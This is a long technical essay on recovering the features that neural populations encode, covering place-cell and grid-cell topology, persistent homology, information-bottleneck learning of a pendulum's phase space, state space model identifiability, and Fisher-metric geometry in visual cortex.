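Equal mutual information doesn't guarantee that even these properties survive. Let x and y be a rat's position in a square box, each as a fraction of the box's side, and build a single number w by taking digits from x and y in turn. For x = 0.4725 and y = 0.3816, w is 0.43782156. Anyone who has w can recover x from the odd-numbered digits and y from the even-numbered ones, so w carries exactly as much information about neural activity as the pair does. (A few numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, and need a convention, but they have probability zero.)

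Yet w has one dimension instead of two, and it does not preserve neighbourhoods. In a box 1.5 metres wide, the positions (0.4999, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2) are 0.15 mm apart, but their values of w are 0.429 and 0.52. The w values 0.42999999 and 0.43 are almost equal, but they belong to positions 15 cm apart.

Mutual information alone cannot rule out w, so we need another assumption. Continuity is a plausible one because tuning curves are smooth. If a neuron's average response changes gradually as the rat moves, the same response plotted against w will generally jump at 0.43 and at many other values. Recordings can't prove continuity, since a steep slope can fit a finite number of measurements as well as a jump can.

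Suppose the feature space is closed and bounded, the population's average response varies continuously with the feature, and no two feature values give the same average response. By a standard theorem, the map from average responses back to features is then also continuous, so the set of average responses has the same topology as the feature space. Any two feature spaces that meet these conditions therefore have the same topology, and one can in principle find it from the neural activity alone.

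### Holes from cells that fire together

In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, Curto and Itskov (2008) showed how to do this for place cells. If two place cells fire within the same quarter of a second, their place fields (the regions where they fire) probably overlap, and we can infer this without knowing where the fields are.

The method draws a point for each cell, joins two points if the cells fire together, and fills in a triangle if three cells fire together. Suppose cells A to E fire in the pairs AB, BC, CD, DE and EA, but never in threes. The five edges form an empty ring, so the fields must surround a hole, a region that the rat cannot enter. If the groups ABC, ACD and ADE also occur, three triangles fill the ring and there is no hole. If the fields are convex, a theorem in algebraic topology guarantees that the drawing has the same holes as the region the fields cover.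 A continuous relabelling can make a convex field concave, but the theorem still holds if every field and every overlap is in one piece and has no holes.

Curto and Itskov simulated 70 place cells in environments with zero to four holes. The method found the correct topology in nearly all of the 300 trials per environment when there was little noise, and in more than half when 10% of each cell's spikes occurred at random times. When they pooled spikes from different environments, the result always had higher-dimensional holes, which a flat floor cannot have. The method can therefore show that a population does not encode one flat space. *Spatial representability of neuronal activity* uses related topological tests to check whether neurons' responses fit a single coherent space.

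To recover distances as well, Curto and Itskov had to assume that the fields are of similar size. Under that assumption, two groups that share most of their cells represent nearby places. With 90 simulated cells, the average error in distance was 3.6% of the box's side, but it grew quickly when field sizes varied widely. A continuous relabelling of position changes the sizes of the fields without changing which cells fire together, so the distances come from the assumption about size.

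### From points to a barcode

Deciding which cells "fire together" requires a threshold. Persistent homology tries all thresholds instead of choosing one. *The importance of forgetting* recounts that researchers later applied it to place cells too. The method usually treats the population's activity at each moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. It then links all points closer than some distance, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, and tracks the holes as the linking distance grows.

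Eight points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 are enough to show the steps. The number of independent loops in a connected network of 8 points is the number of links minus 7. Triangles then fill some of these loops.

| Linking distance | Links | Independent loops | Loops filled by triangles | Loops left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.77 to 1.41 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.41 to 1.85 | 16 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
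| 1.85 to 2 | 24 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

The loop appears at 0.77 and disappears at 1.85, so the method draws a bar of length 1.08 for it. Another set of bars tracks the separate pieces, which merge into one at 0.77. Noise adds loops that disappear soon after they appear, so their bars are short. The full set of bars is called the barcode, and its long bars are evidence of holes in the shape the points came from.

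The lengths of the bars depend on the distances between points as well as on topology. If we flatten the circle to a tenth of its height, the same eight points produce no loop with a bar longer than 0.02, although the ellipse still has a hole. A relabelling that leaves the true topology unchanged can therefore prevent the method from detecting it.

### A torus in the entorhinal cortex

Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. They belong to modules, in which the cells share the same spacing and orientation but have patterns shifted relative to one another. If the rat moves by exactly one period of the pattern, the whole module returns to the same activity. The rat's position is thus a sufficient feature for the module but not a minimal one.

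If positions that produce the same activity count as one point, a single rhombus-shaped tile remains. A rat that leaves the tile on one side re-enters it on the opposite side, so gluing opposite sides together produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Its barcode should have four long bars: one for a single connected piece, two for loops (around the ring and around the tube) and one for the cavity inside the tube.

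In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. Their main analysis left out grid cells that were also tuned to head direction. For each module and condition, they took the 15,000 most active moments, reduced the activity to six dimensions and selected 1,200 representative points. They counted a bar as long if it was longer than every bar of its kind in 1,000 shuffles. Each shuffle shifted every cell's spikes in time by a different random amount, which preserved each cell's firing pattern but destroyed the coordination between cells.

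| Condition | Modules with the barcode of a torus |
|---|---|
| Foraging in a 1.5-metre square box | 6 of 6 |
| Running on a wheel-shaped track | 6 of 6 |
| REM sleep | 5 of 6 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 4 of 6 |

One module, with only 72 cells, showed no torus in either kind of sleep. Another showed none in slow-wave sleep, but the torus appeared when Gardner and colleagues used only its 69 cells that fire in bursts. As controls, they analysed simulated grid-cell networks and points drawn from ideal tori, and both gave the same four long bars, along with short ones like those in the recordings.

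Because other shapes can have the same barcode, they also used the two loops to assign a pair of angles to each moment. The great majority of cells fired around a single location on the resulting torus, and its axes crossed at 60°, as a hexagonal pattern requires. A cell's preferred location on the torus differed by an average of 31.5° between the box and the track, compared with 135.8° when they shuffled the cells. The difference between the box and sleep was also about 30°. A sleeping rat isn't moving through a box, so the torus does not depend on the rat's current position.

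In five of the six modules, spikes recorded in the box carried more information about position on the torus than about position in the box. Gardner and colleagues decoded position on the torus from the activity of the other cells in the module, so it can also reflect moments when the module's activity departs from the rat's location. If it were a function of position in the box, the data processing inequality would rule out this result. The torus and the box are not relabellings of each other, so mutual information can rank them. The comparison may slightly favour the torus, because the same 15 × 15 grid of bins covers the whole box in one case and a single tile in the other.

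### How strong is the evidence for a torus?

A sphere with two circles attached at one point has the same four long bars in its barcode as a torus. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, therefore applied a stricter test to the same recordings, using the cup product, an algebraic operation that combines two loops. The product is nonzero on a torus, where the two loops together sweep out the surface, and zero on the sphere with two circles. Gardner and colleagues had found the barcode of a torus in 24 of 27 combinations of module and condition, and the stricter test confirmed 17.

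In two of the combinations that failed, all four long bars were present, but the cavity appeared only after the longest-lived loop had closed. Ivshina and colleagues suggest that other combinations failed because of low cell counts, mixed cell types or their thinning of the data, so those failures are weak evidence against a torus.

The barcode is also stronger evidence if the activity is known to form a surface. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, a shape's holes determine its topology if the shape is two-dimensional around every point, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable. The sphere with two circles is not two-dimensional along the circles or at the point where they meet the sphere. The single firing fields that Gardner and colleagues found across both angles would also be hard to explain with such a shape.

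di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, raise a different concern. They replaced the yes-or-no verdict with two scores between 0 and 1, which measure how closely the bars for loops and cavities match those of an ideal torus. Then they shifted each spike by a random amount. Once the typical shift exceeded a critical value, between 103 and 484 milliseconds depending on the module, the scores dropped sharply. The hexagonal firing maps of single cells hardly changed. A rat running at 20 cm per second covers only 6 cm in 300 milliseconds, which barely blurs a map averaged over a whole session, but persistent homology depends on which cells are active at the same moment.

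In simulations by di Sarra and colleagues, hexagonal firing fields produced barcodes like the real ones much more reliably when the firing rates also oscillated at about 4 and 8 cycles per second. When the team analysed random moments from the recordings instead of the most active ones, the scores fell drastically. The four long bars therefore depend on timing and preprocessing as well as the hexagonal pattern.

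The torus has nevertheless appeared in other animals and with other methods. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, using both electrical recordings and calcium imaging, which detects activity by fluorescence. The mice can run only forwards or backwards, so the second dimension of the torus does not come from two-dimensional movement during the experiment.

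### A model with a torus built in

A researcher who already expects a torus can build it into a latent variable model. Bjerke, Schott and colleagues (2023) did this with a variant of the variational autoencoder in *Understanding Neural Coding on Latent Manifolds by Sharing Features and Dividing Ensembles*. The encoder turns spikes into positions on one or more tori. In the decoder, which is much simpler than usual, each neuron has a preferred location on a torus, and its firing rate falls with distance from that location. In the simplest version, all neurons share the same bump-shaped tuning curve. Training adjusts the positions and tuning curves to predict the spikes, without any information about where the rat was.

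They applied the model to 294 cells from two of the modules recorded by Gardner and colleagues, without giving it the cells' module labels. They trained it from 20 random starting points and kept the run with the highest likelihood. The resulting model assigned 83% of the cells to the same module as the original study, or 90% after they excluded about 50 cells per module whose firing was least informative about the rat's position. On the inferred tori, the cells' firing fields were compact, like those found with persistent homology.

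Bjerke and colleagues chose the torus in advance, so this result is not independent evidence that the activity forms one. They note that one could instead fit several shapes and compare their likelihoods. The model does add a measure of distance, which topology lacks. If every neuron must have a round bump of the same width, a relabelling that stretches part of the torus makes the bumps there too wide, and the model fits worse.

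The model's two axes are at right angles, while the axes of the grid pattern cross at 60°, so a round firing field on the floor becomes an ellipse about 1.7 times as long as it is wide in the model's coordinates. The shared bump is round and cannot match that ellipse. Bjerke and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and leave open whether the encoder compensates for it.

### Coordinates, distances and meaning

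Even without stretching, a torus has many equally valid pairs of angles. If φ₁ and φ₂ describe every point, so do φ₁ and φ₁ + φ₂, because subtracting φ₁ from the sum recovers φ₂. The starting point and direction of each angle are arbitrary too. Gardner and colleagues used the rat's known position in the box to align the angles so that they could compare tori across modules and conditions.

*Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces* (Yao and Yoon, 2025) shows how much of the rat's path one can recover without such help. If an angle changes from 350° to 10° between successive moments, the rat has probably moved 20° forwards into the next tile rather than 340° back across the same one. The method therefore records the second angle as 370°. Repeating this at each step unrolls the path on the torus into a path on a plane.

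For 111 cells from one module, the unrolled path matched the rat's path over 20-second stretches, up to an affine map. After Yao and Yoon fitted the best affine map to each stretch, the average error was 9.5% of the box's size, compared with 23.7% for mismatched stretches. Over the whole 21 minutes, the unrolled path was distorted, possibly because small errors in the unrolling accumulated. Yao and Yoon suggest that other modules, place cells or visual landmarks could remove the affine ambiguity, though it is unclear whether the brain needs to.

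Topology does not determine the metric, the rule for measuring distances on the torus. A square pattern of firing fields also gives a torus, and in simulations by di Sarra and colleagues its barcodes resembled those of real grid cells. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) trains networks whose activity must lie on a torus, and finds that hexagonal patterns emerge robustly for some sizes of the torus. It leaves open whether a torus with other proportions, or a different angle between its two loops, would support different patterns that work equally well. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* reports that the torus-like surface expands when the animal runs faster, so its distances can change while its topology apparently stays the same.

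*Hexagons all the way down* offers one proposal for the metric, that grid cells form a conformal isometric map. In such a map, equally small steps in any direction change the population's activity by the same amount. The proposal ties distances on the torus to distances on the floor, so it already assumes that the torus represents physical space.

We cannot confirm that assumption from the barcode. Gardner and colleagues point out that the pitch and azimuth of a bat's head also form a torus. *Three types of remapping with linear decoders* (Martín-Sánchez, Machens and Podlaski, 2025) describes a model of place cells in which one angle can represent position on a track and the other a non-spatial variable, such as odour concentration.

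The evidence linking grid cells to physical space comes from comparing their activity with the animal's movement, and the correspondence between the two can change. In the head-fixed mice, the torus stayed the same across sessions while its alignment with a virtual track shifted, sometimes even when the experimenters had changed nothing. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* reports that in mice learning a new environment, pairs of grid cells in the same module similarly kept their correlations from run to run while their firing fields moved. The same point on the torus can therefore correspond to different places on different runs, so researchers have to establish the correspondence again each time.

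## A filmed pendulum: using prediction over time

We know which variables describe a swinging pendulum, whereas nobody knows for certain which variables the activity of grid cells represents. A pendulum's angle and angular velocity (how fast it turns, and in which direction) determine all its later motion, so together they are its state. A researcher can film a pendulum, train a neural network on only the pixels, and compare the features it learns with the true state. The task isn't trivial, because a single frame shows the angle but not the velocity. The angle also repeats after a full turn, so the space of all states is a cylinder, with the angle running around it and the velocity along it.

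Here we narrow the choice of features by assuming that they should predict their own future. We can state this assumption in terms of mutual information, so we first check how much it narrows the choice by itself.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. It looks for a representation Z of some data X that keeps what X reveals about another variable Y and drops the rest. It does so by minimising the loss

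L = I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where the number β sets how much a bit about Y is worth compared with the cost of a bit about X.

Let X be the current frame of a filmed pendulum and Y the next frame. Suppose the pendulum has 32 equally likely states, each leading to a different next state, and a lamp in the background takes one of eight brightness levels at random in every frame. With β = 2, four representations compare as follows.

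| Representation Z | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and lamp | 8 | 5 | −2 |
| State alone | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| State, with neighbouring states merged in pairs | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| State, as a random serial number | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The compression term, I(X;Z), removes information about the lamp, which doesn't help prediction. But this term is also a mutual information, so an invertible relabelling of Z leaves it unchanged, and the serial numbers score the same as the state in its natural order. Exact compression can reduce a sufficient feature to a minimal one, but it cannot choose between invertible relabellings of that feature.

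When X and Y are both films, it makes sense to compress both. The symmetric information bottleneck gives each its own representation and minimises

L = I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) − β I(Z_X;Z_Y).

The method now predicts features from other features, so no network has to reconstruct the pixels. All three terms are mutual informations, so relabelling Z_X and Z_Y doesn't change them.

### From pixels to a state

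Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, turned the symmetric loss into a method for films, which they call DySIB. They used 1,200 simulated films of one frictionless pendulum, each starting from a different angle and velocity. Every film lasts one second and has 60 frames of 28 × 28 pixels. The method works like this:

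1. Cut each film into pairs of windows. The past window holds two consecutive frames, and the future window starts one frame later, so the two windows share a frame.
2. Pass each frame through an encoder that turns its 784 pixels into 32 numbers. Combine the numbers for the two frames into the mean and variance of a normal distribution over two latent variables, and draw Z_X from it. Treat the future window the same way, with the same weights, so that past and future use the same coordinates.
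3. Give Z_X to a small-step predictor, a network that outputs a change δ and an uncertainty. The predicted future is Z_X + δ.
4. Score each past in a batch of 1,024 against each future by how probable the predictor makes that future, and use the scores in the InfoNCE estimate of I(Z_X;Z_Y).
5. Adjust all the networks to raise this estimate, with β = 100, while keeping the latent variables close to a standard normal distribution.

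The small step reflects how physicists describe motion, as a rate of change. A pendulum's state can't change much in a sixtieth of a second.

Martini and colleagues chose the number of latent variables by increasing it until the estimated information stopped rising, which happened at two, the true number. The same test gave a window length of two frames. One frame was enough to recover the angle accurately, and adding the second sharply reduced the error in the velocity. When they allowed eight latent variables, the points still lay on a surface of about two dimensions.

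The test works only because the encoders are continuous functions of modest size, which can't pack angle and velocity into a single number by interleaving their digits. The estimate grew by about one bit each time the number of training films doubled, so the height of the plateau is not a property of the pendulum.

Between four and eight films were enough to recover the pendulum's angle accurately, while recovering its velocity took about 256. With 1,000 films, the latent variables formed a ring, with the angle varying around the ring and the velocity varying outwards from the centre. Full turns of the pendulum appeared as loops around the central hole, and small swings appeared as closed curves around the point representing the pendulum at rest. Apart from a rotation and a reflection, the ring closely matched a plot of the true states.

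These results come from the best of ten training runs for each setting. With two latent variables, a small network that read the angle from the latent variables had an error of 0.28° in the best run but 13.5° on average. With eight latent variables, the average error was 0.23°. Martini and colleagues chose the runs by their estimated information on new films, which requires no knowledge of the true state. This criterion can be used to reject a run that lost information, but not to choose between runs that kept all of it in different coordinates.

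### What the normal distribution adds

Martini and colleagues write that any smooth invertible transformation of the latent variables leaves the predictive information unchanged, and they call the match with the textbook picture unexpected. Predictive information alone therefore cannot explain the match.

Part of the answer is in the compression terms. The exact I(X;Z) is too hard to compute, so DySIB uses an upper bound, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the encoder's output for each window and a standard normal distribution. The bound splits into two parts:

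bound = I(X;Z) + divergence of the overall distribution of Z from the standard normal.

A relabelling can change the second part but not the first. For a single standard normal latent variable, adding 3 to every value raises the bound by 4.5 nats, and multiplying every value by 10 raises it by 47 nats. The bound therefore favours latent variables centred on zero with a variance near 1.

This preference is weak because β = 100 gives predictive information a hundred times more weight. Adding 3 to the latent variable for both windows raises the loss by 9 nats, as much as losing 0.09 nats of predictive information would. The preference is also incomplete, because Martini and colleagues note that even an exactly normal distribution would leave the same ambiguity, including rotations and swirls, that prevents nonlinear independent component analysis from finding a unique solution. On the pendulum's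 ring, a swirl would bend the straight spokes of equal angle into spirals. The latent variables also aren't exactly normal, since the ring has a hole in the middle.

The small-step predictor probably adds little, because its steps and uncertainties can vary from point to point to compensate for most smooth stretching. However, it treats the errors in the two latent variables as independent, which somewhat favors certain axes over others. The tendency of small networks to learn simple maps may better explain the straight spokes.

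Martini and colleagues also had to choose how to plot the true states for comparison, because there is no single natural way to draw a cylinder as a flat, round picture. They used the angle as direction and the velocity, plus a constant, as distance from the centre, since the normal distribution favours a round cloud. A plot with the opposite velocities on the outside would describe the pendulum equally well. The dimension, the hole and the arrangement of swings and full turns are solid findings because they don't depend on such choices. The spacing depends on them, and Martini and colleagues accept that the match holds only up to local changes of coordinates.

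### Coordinates from the motion itself

Because two correct models can look very different, Martini and colleagues would like a canonical form, a standard set of coordinates into which any equivalent model could be converted. They propose splitting the linear part of the dynamics into normal modes, which evolve independently, and ordering the modes by their eigenvalues. A mode's eigenvalue gives its rate of growth, decay or rotation.

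Small swings of the pendulum show what this would achieve. They have a period of about 1.16 seconds, or 70 frames. They may trace a tilted ellipse in one model's coordinates and a circle in another's. But near the resting point, every smooth relabelling acts like a linear map, which leaves the eigenvalues of the dynamics unchanged. These eigenvalues correspond to a rotation of 5.2° per frame in all models, so we can choose coordinates in which the state moves in a circle at that rate during small swings.

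The circle's size and starting point remain arbitrary. Far from the resting point, the linear part describes the motion poorly, because wide swings take longer than narrow ones and a pendulum making full turns doesn't swing back. Martini and colleagues leave open whether normal modes are enough or a more flexible construction is necessary.

For the pendulum, they didn't need a canonical form because they could check how well simple networks decode the true angle and velocity. Where nobody knows the right variables, they suggest testing forecasts under new conditions instead. They also warn that prediction can favour the wrong features. A lamp that flickers at random is left out of the latent variables, but a lamp whose brightness is constant within each film and differs between films can end up in them, because it helps to match pasts with futures.

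Prediction can also recover the hidden constants of a system, again only up to a curved relabelling. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories*, simulated waves in an excitable medium, a model of nerve impulses, with two constants that varied between systems. Their encoder summarised one run of a system in a few numbers, which another network used to predict a different run of the same system. Two numbers were enough, and a quadratic function of them matched the true constants almost perfectly on new systems (R² = 0.99) and gave better predictions than a linear function. The paper has no theorem that explains why the correspondence is so smooth.

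### One recording, two circuits

A recording of neurons is like a film, with firing rates in place of pixels. Neuroscientists often describe it with a state space model, in which a few latent variables change over time according to a fixed rule and each neuron's activity depends on their current values. They hope to learn from the rule how the circuit works, for example whether one variable suppresses another.

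In the simplest case, both the rule and the neurons' responses are linear. One example has two latent variables, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons. At each step, x₁ shrinks to 0.9 of its value and x₂ to half. We can replace x₁ with the sum s = x₁ + x₂.

| | Using x₁ and x₂ | Using s and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Next value of the first variable | 0.9x₁ | 0.9s − 0.4x₂ |
| Next value of x₂ | 0.5x₂ | 0.5x₂ |
| Neuron 1 | x₁ | s − x₂ |
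| Neuron 2 | x₁ + x₂ | s |
| Neuron 3 | x₂ | x₂ |
| Apparent circuit | Two variables that ignore each other | x₂ suppresses s |

The two models predict the same activity in all three neurons at every step. Adding noise to the latent variables doesn't distinguish the models if the noise in one variable may correlate with the noise in the other. Any invertible linear map of the latent variables gives another model with the same predictions. The data do determine the eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.5, and so how fast the activity fades. Choosing normal modes would always give x₁ and x₂ here, because normal modes by definition don't interact. They are convenient, but a researcher who uses them assumes there is no suppression.

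A common way to reduce the ambiguity is to borrow distances from the neurons. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of rats that heard clicks from the left and the right and had to turn towards the side with more. In their model each neuron's firing rate depends on a weighted sum of latent variables z. If W is the table of weights, many combinations of W and z give the same rates. They therefore factorised W by singular value decomposition,

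W = U S Vᵀ,

and replaced z with z̃ = S Vᵀz, so that Wz = Uz̃. The columns of U have length 1 and are perpendicular, so distances and angles between latent states now equal those between the neurons' weighted sums. Only rotations and reflections remain. To fix the axes, they simulated 5,000 trajectories and took the direction of greatest variance as the first axis.

This convention gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on which neurons the electrodes pick up. In the three-neuron example, the direction in which only x₁ changes and the direction in which only x₂ changes are 90° apart on a plot of x₁ against x₂, 45° apart on a plot of s against x₂, and 60° apart after the singular value decomposition. If the electrodes had also picked up a fourth neuron that behaved exactly like the third, this last angle would have been 66°.

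In Luo and colleagues' model, the clicks first push the latent state along one direction, and then the state's own dynamics take over and carry it in a largely perpendicular one. They propose that the rat commits to a decision at this turn. The path turns whatever the coordinates, but the nearly right angle is a fact about the recorded neurons, and stretching the latent space would change both the angle and the relative speeds of the two kinds of motion. The strongest evidence for commitment doesn't depend on angles. Luo and colleagues used a simplified model to estimate the time of the turn in each trial, and found that clicks before that time influenced the rat's choice while clicks after it did not.

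### Perturbing the circuit

An experimenter can tell the two circuits in the table apart by interfering, even if they predict the same recordings. Suppose an electrode sets x₁ to 3, whatever its value was before, and leaves x₂ alone. The new x₁ no longer depends on the past, but the new s, 3 + 0.5x₂, still does. A model that requires the stimulated variable to lose its dependence on the past must therefore use x₁.

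Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, build on this idea. An earlier version by Amin Nejatbakhsh and Yixin Wang required linear dynamics, which rules out common behaviour such as switching between two stable states. The new model replaces the linear rule with an arbitrary smooth function g:

next x = m × g(x) + Bu + noise.

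Here u is the stimulation, B determines which latent variables the stimulation reaches, and m is 0 for those variables and 1 for the rest. Tolle and colleagues prove that the ambiguity shrinks in stages.

| Assumptions | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Smooth, one-to-one map from latent variables to noise-free activity; normal noise with the same covariance everywhere | Invertible linear maps and shifts |
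| Also: stimulation overwrites its targets, and the latent state can take any value | Mixing only within groups of variables that always receive stimulation together |
| Also: for every pair of variables, some stimulation reaches exactly one of them | Order, scale and shift |

(All three results also need the dynamics not to collapse the space around at least one point, and a type of measurement noise that doesn't erase the signal. Normal and Poisson noise both qualify.)

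The first row rules out curved relabellings without any stimulation, because it assumes that the noise has the same size everywhere. If z has noise of size 0.1 everywhere, then z³ has noise of about 0.075 near z = 0.5 and 1.2 near z = 2, so a model built on z³ breaks the assumption. To prove this in general, suppose a function ψ turns the true latent variables into another valid set. Relabelling multiplies the probability of the next state, given the present one, by a Jacobian factor that depends only on the next state. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to both states removes this factor. With constant normal noise, the remaining expression doesn't depend on the next state in the true model, but in the other model it contains the slope of ψ at the next state. The two expressions can be equal only if that slope is the same everywhere, so ψ must be a linear map plus a shift.

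A frictionless pendulum has no such noise, and DySIB's predictor may use a different uncertainty at each point, so this theorem doesn't apply here. Where the theorem does apply, recordings without stimulation still can't resolve the linear ambiguity shown in the table of two circuits.

The method worked well in simulations, where Tolle and colleagues knew the true latent variables. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, recovered and true variables had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for a linear model. For a simulated decision circuit with two stable states, the linear model merged the two. Recovery improved from near chance with no stimulation to nearly perfect with about 600 pulses, and pulses of varied strength helped more than constant ones.

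In the same simulations, the models reconstructed held-out activity almost perfectly even when they had recovered the wrong latent variables. Forecasts made from an initial state, without using later activity, were a much better guide to whether a model had recovered the right ones.

Tolle and colleagues also fitted both models to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of a macaque, with 12 stimulation sites, and from the brain of one person with epilepsy, with 50 stimulation sites. In both, the nonlinear model predicted responses to stimulation better than the linear one. For a site in the human brain left out of training, the nonlinear model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. That site was 3.5 mm from the nearest training site, and the theorems don't cover sites without training data.

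The nonlinear model forecasts better, but this doesn't prove that it found the true variables, because the real experiments may not meet the theorem's conditions. A current pulse may add to a circuit's activity without erasing its dependence on the past. In simulations, recovery of the true variables was almost perfect when stimulation fully overwrote its targets, declined as the stimulation became softer, and was poor when the pulse only added to the existing activity. The last row of the theorem also requires stimulation to separate every pair of variables. By the models' estimates, it separated 93% of the pairs in the macaque and only 44% in the human patient.

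Even when every condition holds, the recovered variables are the ones that the electrodes can set separately. If an electrode set the sum s to 3 and left x₂ alone, the method would return s and x₂, together with the suppression, even though the recordings without stimulation would be the same as before. These variables are "true" in a reasonable sense, since the experimenter learns from them what each electrode will do. But another set of electrodes in the same circuit could give different variables.

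### Computing without choosing coordinates

The brain may not need to identify one true feature space. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on what it calls latent processing units, small sets of latent variables that follow their own dynamics within a large network. Each variable is a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates. As with linear filters, this definition excludes curved relabellings but allows every invertible linear map.

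Suppose a muscle needs the command x₁ + 2x₂ from the three-neuron circuit. In the other coordinates, the same command is s + x₂. Whichever latent variables we use, the command equals the summed activity of neurons 2 and 3. A downstream cell with equal connections to those two neurons receives the right command, and nothing in the brain has to compute x₁, x₂ or s separately.

This works for commands that are weighted sums of the latent variables, but many useful commands are not. Dinc and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of model networks, a weighted sum can still approximate any smooth function of the latent variables, although the network may need one extra latent variable. In effect, the network's dynamics compute the nonlinear function and store the result in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

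Some supporting evidence comes from recordings of about 3,600 neurons per mouse, across up to eight areas of the neocortex. The mice had to lick in response to one stimulus and hold back in response to another. In every area, linear decoders identified the type of trial about as well as nonlinear ones. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because the decoders only had to distinguish two types of trial, and decoding a signal doesn't show that other brain areas read it the same way.

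The theory also distinguishes neurons that carry information about a latent variable from neurons that help compute it. Dinc and colleagues trained a network to remember one of four states, then added 100 neurons that followed the latent variables but had no weight in the sums that define those variables. The added neurons had tuning curves like those of the original neurons, so recordings would show that they carried information about the remembered state. Disturbing the original neurons changed the memory, but disturbing the added ones did not, even though random connections linked the two groups.

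## Images in visual areas V1 and V4: using a distance between stimuli

A researcher can use neural responses to define a distance between stimuli instead of choosing coordinates for them. Two photographs are close if the responses to them are hard to tell apart, and distant if the responses rarely overlap. The stimuli can then be relabelled freely as long as each pair keeps its distance. In a flat space, these distances determine the stimulus coordinates up to rotations, reflections and shifts.

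There are many ways to turn neural responses into distances between stimuli. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information in neural populations* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) derives one from a short list of requirements, shows that it has an exact relation to mutual information, and applies it to recordings from two areas of a macaque's visual cortex, V1 and the later area V4. The derivation takes the stimulus coordinates as given, and other coordinates lead to other distances, although the paper describes its result as unique.

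### Distances between average responses

The simplest approach is to plot the average response to each stimulus in a space with one axis per neuron and measure the distances between the points. Neuroscientists call the full set of distances the representational geometry. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Xue-Xin Wei explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* how this geometry relates to tuning curves and to information.

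If the noise is normal and equally large in every direction, the distance between two points in the response space determines how well an ideal observer can tell the two stimuli apart. If the noise is larger in some directions, one first rescales the space to make it equal. For independent neurons with Poisson noise, taking the square root of each spike count does roughly this. There is no agreed method for other kinds of noise that vary with the stimulus.

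Suppose a population of neurons responds to the orientation of a grating. If the tuning curves are narrow, gratings 30° apart may already drive separate groups of neurons, and the responses to them are then as far apart as the responses to gratings 90° apart. If the curves are wide, gratings 30° apart drive many of the same neurons, so the responses to them are much closer together than the responses to gratings 90° apart. The distances depend on the tuning curves, but one can't recover the curves from the distances, because rotating the whole cloud of responses changes every neuron's tuning curve and leaves every distance the same.

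Given a fixed noise model and the frequency of each stimulus, the geometry determines the mutual information, but different geometries can give the same mutual information. Suppose one neuron responds to four equally likely gratings, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, with average rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second neuron with the same noise responds with rates of 1, 3, 2 and 4. The two neurons carry the same amount of information about the gratings, because they differ only in which grating evokes which rate. But the gratings at 0° and 45° are 1 apart for the first neuron and 2 apart for the second.

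### The Fisher metric

For a stimulus that varies continuously, we can build up distances from very small steps. Fisher information measures how sharply the response distribution changes with the stimulus:

J(x) = average of [ ∂ ln p(r|x) / ∂x ]².

If the stimulus changes from x to x + dx, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two response distributions is about ½ J(x) dx². The length of this step is √(J(x)) dx. Such a rule for measuring small steps is called a metric. The distance between two stimuli is the length of the shortest path between them. When the stimulus has several variables, J is a matrix, because the response can be more sensitive in some directions than in others. For normal noise of variance s and a tuning curve f, J(x) = f′(x)²/s.

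Fisher distances don't depend on the units of the stimulus. If we measure x in millimetres instead of centimetres, √J becomes ten times smaller and the same step in x becomes ten times as many units, so their product doesn't change. Vastola, Cohen and Drugowitsch (2022) use this property in *Is the information geometry of probabilistic population codes learnable?*, for a model whose neurons encode the parameters of a probability distribution. The recordings determine those parameters only up to an invertible linear map, but the Fisher matrix changes with the map so that all distances stay the same.

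Čencov's theorem gives a reason to prefer the Fisher metric. Under mild conditions, it is the only metric, up to overall scale, that meets two requirements. The length of a small step from a stimulus must depend only on the response distribution at that stimulus and on how that distribution starts to change. The length must also stay the same when we rewrite the responses without losing information about the stimulus. An invertible relabelling of the responses loses no information, so the metric does not depend on the neurons' units or axes.

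However, a metric that depends only on small steps doesn't capture confusions between distant stimuli. In the folded-line example, Kriegeskorte and Wei compare straight, bent and folded lines of average responses to the same 30 stimuli. The lines have the same length, so the integral of √J is the same for all three, 30 with low noise and 6 with five times as much noise. Folding the line still lowers the mutual information.

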